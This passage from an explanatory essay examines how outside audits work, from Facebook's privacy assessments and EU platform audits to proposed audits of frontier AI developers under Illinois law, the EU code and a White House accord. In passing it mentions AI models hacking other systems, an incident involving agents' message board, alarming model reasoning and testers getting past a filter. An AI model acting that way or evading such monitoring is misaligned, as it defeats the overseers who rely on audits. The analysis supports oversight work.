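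An earlier PwC assessment had come closer to finding the problem. In November 2018 The New York Times reported that when PwC tested Facebook's data-sharing partnerships in 2013, it found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked whether partners followed its rules. PwC still reached a favourable overall conclusion, and the public version of the report included that conclusion but blacked out the more useful finding about partner checks.

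The lawyer Megan Gray criticised the FTC's whole approach in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), arguing that these assessments were not audits in the ordinary sense, partly because the assessor could rely heavily on what the company's managers asserted. The FTC seems to have accepted some of this. In July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, alleging among other things that the company had not properly dealt with the privacy risks from outside developers. The new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests rather than rely primarily on management's word, and it forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor.

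This is a single, notorious case, so it doesn't show how often privacy assessments fail. But it fits Power's argument closely, because PwC assessed the programme that Facebook had set up, while the harm had come through what outside developers did with the data.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to commission an independent audit every year at their own expense. Auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the act, which include assessing the "systemic risks" its service creates and taking reasonable measures against them. Their opinion must be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.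 The platform must also publish the audit report.

The law contains some safeguards. An auditor can't earn a fee that depends on the result, can't have provided related services to the platform in the previous year, and must stop auditing the platform after ten years. But the platform still picks the auditor, and Gujarat's old system failed even though it limited auditors to three years at a plant.

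Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024, and accounting firms had done most of the audits. Auditors gave several platforms negative opinions, but these are hard to interpret because, under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion about any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that published a required notice in the wrong form can receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored a risk to children, and readers have to go through hundreds of pages to tell the two cases apart.

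Auditors have the most trouble with the vaguest duties. They can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but they struggle to judge whether its measures against harm to public debate are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", because nobody has settled what that requires. Auditors have had to work partly from definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. If a platform defines an adequate risk assessment as one that covers every topic on a list, its auditor may pass a shallow assessment that does so.

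The legal scholar Daphne Keller objected more broadly in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that rules like these push platforms to turn judgements about users' speech into standard procedures that they can count and show to an auditor. Staff may then favour decisions that are easy to document over better ones. This is Power's worry applied to content moderation. Her objection may prove too pessimistic, since researchers have had little time to measure whether audited platforms have become safer.

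### Applying this to AI

Audits in these fields were most informative when auditors worked to a clear standard, examined many similar cases, and could compare their conclusions with independent measurements. Much of AI lacks at least one of these conditions.

| Subject of the audit | Criteria | Similar cases | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Detailed accounting standards | Thousands of companies a year | Restatements, often years later |
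| Factory emissions | A numerical limit for each pollutant | Hundreds of plants | A second reading within weeks |
| Hospital care | Detailed standards of care | Millions of patients | Deaths and readmissions |
| Large online platforms | Broad duties, partly defined by the platforms | A couple of dozen services | Few agreed measures |
| A bank's AI-assisted lending | Lending and discrimination law | Thousands of applicants | Repayment, but only by people who got loans |
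| A frontier developer's releases | Mostly the developer's own framework | A handful a year | Almost none for catastrophic risks |

Banks, employers and public agencies that use AI are often similar enough to the Gujarat factories for regulators to borrow the method. A regulator could assign an auditor to a bank, have a second team decide a random fifth of the audited loan refusals again without seeing the auditor's answers, and base part of the auditor's pay on how well the two sets of decisions agree. Some loan decisions depend on judgement, so the regulator would first have to find out how often two competent reviewers disagree when neither has a reason to cheat.

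Random rechecks deter auditors less when they do few audits. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 plants a year. If each audit has an independent 20 percent chance of being rechecked, the chance that none of the team's audits is rechecked in a year is 0.8^15, or about 4 percent. For an auditor with three frontier developers as clients, that chance is 0.8^3, or about 51 percent. With so few audits, the team doing the rechecks would have to recheck part of every one.

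A recheck also requires something that stays the same between visits. Engineers could return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutants. A second audit team at an AI developer can't observe a meeting that has already happened, and the people it interviews will already know what the first auditor asked.

Researchers in other fields have compared auditors' conclusions with restatements, injuries or deaths. Nobody can yet do this for the most serious AI risks, because there have been no catastrophes to compare with the conclusions. Nobody knows whether smaller failures, such as testers getting past a filter, predict catastrophes, and a developer that concentrates on these failures may reduce them without making a catastrophe less likely.

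The Gujarat plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator. American companies that disclosed weak controls before a restatement were punished more often than those that did not. These findings suggest that an AI regulator should respond to moderate failures as well as disasters, and should treat a weakness more leniently if the developer reported it than if the developer hid it. The evidence for leniency is indirect, because the accounting study examined what happens when regulators do the reverse, and nobody has tested leniency on AI companies.

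## On what terms do outside auditors get inside AI companies?

An auditor can read a developer's decision records only if the developer shares them or someone has the power to compel it to. Most outsiders get access under private contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the terms vary widely and are usually confidential, and developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Some developers don't name their assessors. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will make some audits compulsory, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors sooner.

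### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers by how much confidence readers can place in the conclusion. Each level gives the auditor everything the level below does, and more.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to governance records and staff | Reliance on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Heavy |
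| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems, and samples of training and testing logs | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Moderate: auditors gather direct evidence but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Any decision or process, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Low: auditors assume mainly that their monitoring works |
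| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Several independently selected teams with full access, and unannounced inspections | Almost none: the methods should catch deliberate deception |

Auditors first see decision records and escalation logs at AAL-2, where they might report having "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". An AAL-1 auditor may learn a little about decisions connected with the system, but mostly reads the organisation chart and asks key staff who reports to whom. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor at this level can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and that some other fields wouldn't count this work as an audit.

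In the drug-dose example, an AAL-1 auditor would learn that the safety lead may refuse a release. An AAL-2 auditor who included the May release in the sample would probably find the tester's warning and see that the head of product refused to delay. If the two managers had settled the matter by phone and agreed to keep quiet, the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss it. An AAL-3 auditor might have been in the building when they disagreed.

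When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 but were very unsure. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Many of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so they stand to gain if demand grows. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, which did not cover staff decisions, fell well short of AAL-2.

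By their rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, so secrecy and the shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A developer that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to hire one.

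The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report on each new model, and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the separate sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general.

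The auditor has no explicit duty to check whether developers follow the whistleblower section. This matters because that section should produce good escalation records. Developers must run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, that person doesn't receive the report.

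An auditor can still get some of the same evidence through the framework, which must explain how the developer responds to serious incidents and how it reviews risks before releasing a model. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. To judge whether these people have real authority, the auditor would need to see what happened when one of them objected to something. That gives the auditor a good argument for requesting decision and escalation records.

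The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the law doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about what that includes. Brundage and colleagues suggest rapid independent mediation for such disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The Illinois audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a reader might notice if it doesn't mention any minutes or interviews.

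Developers may restrict note-taking and copying, and may make auditors read material on the developer's premises. These restrictions are sensible for security plans, but they will make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer itself may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general might therefore obtain it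 in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit would therefore risk a fine no larger than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. Embarrassment and customer pressure may do more than the fine to make developers comply.

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". General standards exist, such as the IAASB's, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. The first auditors will have to decide what much of the law means in practice, and if they accept a lenient interpretation, later developers will cite it.

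### What the EU, California and New York require

Developers of the most capable AI models can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its governance commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks, and to give the people responsible adequate resources. Signatories must have internal assurance but need external assurance only "as appropriate", so they can comply without letting an outsider audit their governance.

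The same commitment asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The code suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These signs come closer to evidence of conduct than most legal requirements do, though the company gathers them itself. Elsewhere, the code requires developers to explain to the EU's AI Office how they decided to go ahead with a model, and to have outside evaluators test their models. The testing requirement has some exceptions, including when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

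California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as Illinois does, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. In California, employees who face retaliation can sue the developer and recover their legal fees, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website. Such a lawsuit could reveal internal messages that no auditor has seen, though usually long after the decision was made.

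| Rule | Documents | Model tests | Decision records | Escalation records | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The auditor checks the framework and published reports | The auditor can read results but need not run tests | Yes, where the auditor needs them to judge compliance | Only indirectly, through the assessment of controls | The auditor can check incident responses that the framework covers |
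| EU code | The AI Office receives frameworks and reports on models | Developers test, usually with outside evaluators | The developer explains its decision to the AI Office | Surveys and reporting channels count as signs of a healthy culture | Developers report serious incidents |
| California | Developers publish frameworks and reports | Developers publish summaries | No routine outside check | Developers must run a channel, but no auditor has to check it | Developers report the most serious incidents |
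| New York | Developers publish frameworks and reports | Developers publish summaries | No routine outside check | None | Developers report the most serious incidents |

Illinois therefore goes furthest on conduct, but its reach depends on how hard its auditors press for records. None of these rules would cover the drug-dose company, or most banks, employers and public agencies, unless they also trained frontier models. Their customers and regulators may have to get access in other ways. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy the assistant unless the contract let its auditor read the sign-off records.

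### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US president Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises. Each company should have:

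- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The outside auditor's task is well chosen because it concerns operating effectiveness. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The fourth layer also gives the auditor a forum with some power over managers.

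But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because the state accepts federal rules in place of its own only if their requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

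Because of this order, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor will use. By the board meeting at the end of January, the auditor will have had a few weeks, enough for a quick AAL-1 audit at best. The first board reviews will therefore probably depend on what managers and the internal team report. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company that hires a firm on 30 December will meet its deadline even if the firm delivers nothing until 2028.

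None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents. But those reports wouldn't show outsiders whether an auditor had warned about the cause beforehand.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

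Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from stricter rules about qualifications, so the case for accreditation needs better evidence than Desai's opinion. Such rules could also shut out research nonprofits that know AI models well but have no accreditation. The criticism of the accord is still fair, because its terms call for an independent "auditor or evaluator" without specifying either. Desai also accepts that accountants and model testers each lack some of the other's skills.

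### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said they would welcome outside evaluators who worked inside their companies with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could, in principle, see all five kinds of evidence. For example, they could read an alert when it arrived and ask the next day what staff had done about it.

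The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied on 18 September with an open letter setting out conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports the main demands. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors. They want evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. They also want each company to take in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

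The demand for access to the board is important because most employees can't read board papers or see why executives rejected a recommendation, so an auditor with employee-level access may not be able to either. At OpenAI in July, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's permissions might have known no more about the agents' message board than the incident responders did.

Several evaluators are also harder to win over than one. If one falls under the cultural capture that Lilian Edwards warned about, one from another organisation could notice. Replacing evaluators every year or two would also help, though each new one would need months to learn how the company works.

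Evaluators also need employees to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made its staff more cautious about doing so. A developer could reassure its staff by giving them written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

Even a well-placed evaluator may not be doing an audit. Someone can spend a year inside a company, give useful advice and never report a conclusion, and the company would still benefit from having an evaluator.

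In September, Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, but said when it announced the appointment that this was not how it should work, according to The Next Web. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In October, the Reuters report *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

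The companies' main argument concerns trade secrets, and it is serious. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier developers that have already had research secrets stolen. Suppose a developer spends a year trying ten training methods and finds that one works. An embedded evaluator could learn which one in casual conversation. A competitor that later hired the evaluator could skip the other nine, and the developer would struggle to prove that anyone had broken a confidentiality agreement. Some details are also dangerous to publish. If testers get past a filter, a full account of their method could help criminals do the same before engineers fix the filter.

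Readers sometimes need the information that a company wants to protect. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this can lead to arguments and redactions. Suppose an evaluator finds that engineers changed a model's training 30 times after seeing alarming reasoning. The developer could fairly remove the description of its training data, but if it also removed the number 30, readers would lose the finding.

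The companies and evaluators have discussed two ways to prevent leaks, and both could weaken the audit. One is to have the company's employees watch embedded evaluators. This would discourage copying, but a tester is unlikely to describe an ignored warning while a colleague from another department listens. The company could protect its secrets just as well if it supervised only access to sensitive files and kept interviews private.

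The other idea is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, and other industries have similar rules, but applying it to whole firms would make each evaluation firm more dependent on one client and prevent it from comparing developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, in which a small group sees the confidential material and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict.

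Both companies described more limited demands to Reuters, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

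A company with a right to approve a report, rather than only to remove secrets from it, can delay or block the report because it dislikes the conclusion. Even if it never does so, the evaluator may soften the draft to avoid an argument. If Anthropic's rule for new firms covers Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, Faculty can't publish without Anthropic's permission. Under OpenAI's stated terms, an unfavourable conclusion should survive the removal of secrets, provided that the evaluator, not the company, decides which cuts to tell readers about.

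The companies' positions were changing quickly. Reuters' sources said that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Some developers have already accepted much freer terms, according to a contract that Reuters saw, and let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

A workable contract could let the company propose cuts to the public report for specific reasons and within a fixed time, such as two weeks. The evaluator would decide the conclusion and tell readers if any cut made it hard to understand. Someone both sides trusted would settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues also want boards, executives and sometimes regulators to receive the full report. At least one reader outside management would then know what the public version left out.

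### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Illinois law and the White House accord both let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois law forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Neither the law nor the accord provides an alternative to this arrangement, though Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further.

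The developer could pay for the audit while a regulator chose the auditor. The regulator would draw a name from a list of qualified firms and set the fee, so the auditor would not get more work by pleasing the developer. A similar arrangement was part of the package of changes that removed most of the false reporting in the Gujarat trial. For AI, the list would be short, and few firms would know about both biological weapons and corporate governance, so the regulator could assign a lead auditor who hired specialists. Developers would need a right to object for specific reasons, for example if the lead auditor had just left a competitor, but without a limit on objections they would soon be choosing their own auditors again.

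With pooled funding, every developer would pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so no developer could threaten to withhold a fee. But if each developer still chose its own auditor, auditors would have almost as much reason to please developers as before. Pooled funding therefore works best when somebody else chooses the auditors. It would also need to be compulsory, because a developer with something to hide could decline to contribute. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law. The state could use a similar charge to pay for audits, though the present law doesn't provide for this.

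Auditors could instead spread their work among more clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. Staying under that limit would be hard in frontier AI. A firm that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17 percent of its income from each. If each paid $1 million, the firm would need another $4 million of work elsewhere to bring that share down to 10 percent. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

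Auditors may be tempted to go easy on a developer they hope to join or have just left. A cooling-off period of a year or two between the two jobs reduces that temptation. The drawback is that many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them, and often still own shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine. The Illinois law has no cooling-off period. It bars financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, but for individual auditors it only requires the report to disclose conflicts.

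All these measures give auditors less reason to be lenient, but even a fully independent auditor can do poor work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body modelled on the PCAOB that would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. However, the inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors, and strict licensing could protect established firms from competition.

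Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer looks like the best first step. It removes the auditor's most direct reason to please the client, and a regulator could do it with existing auditors. An inspection body would take longer to build. It would also need to read the full audit reports, and no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see them.
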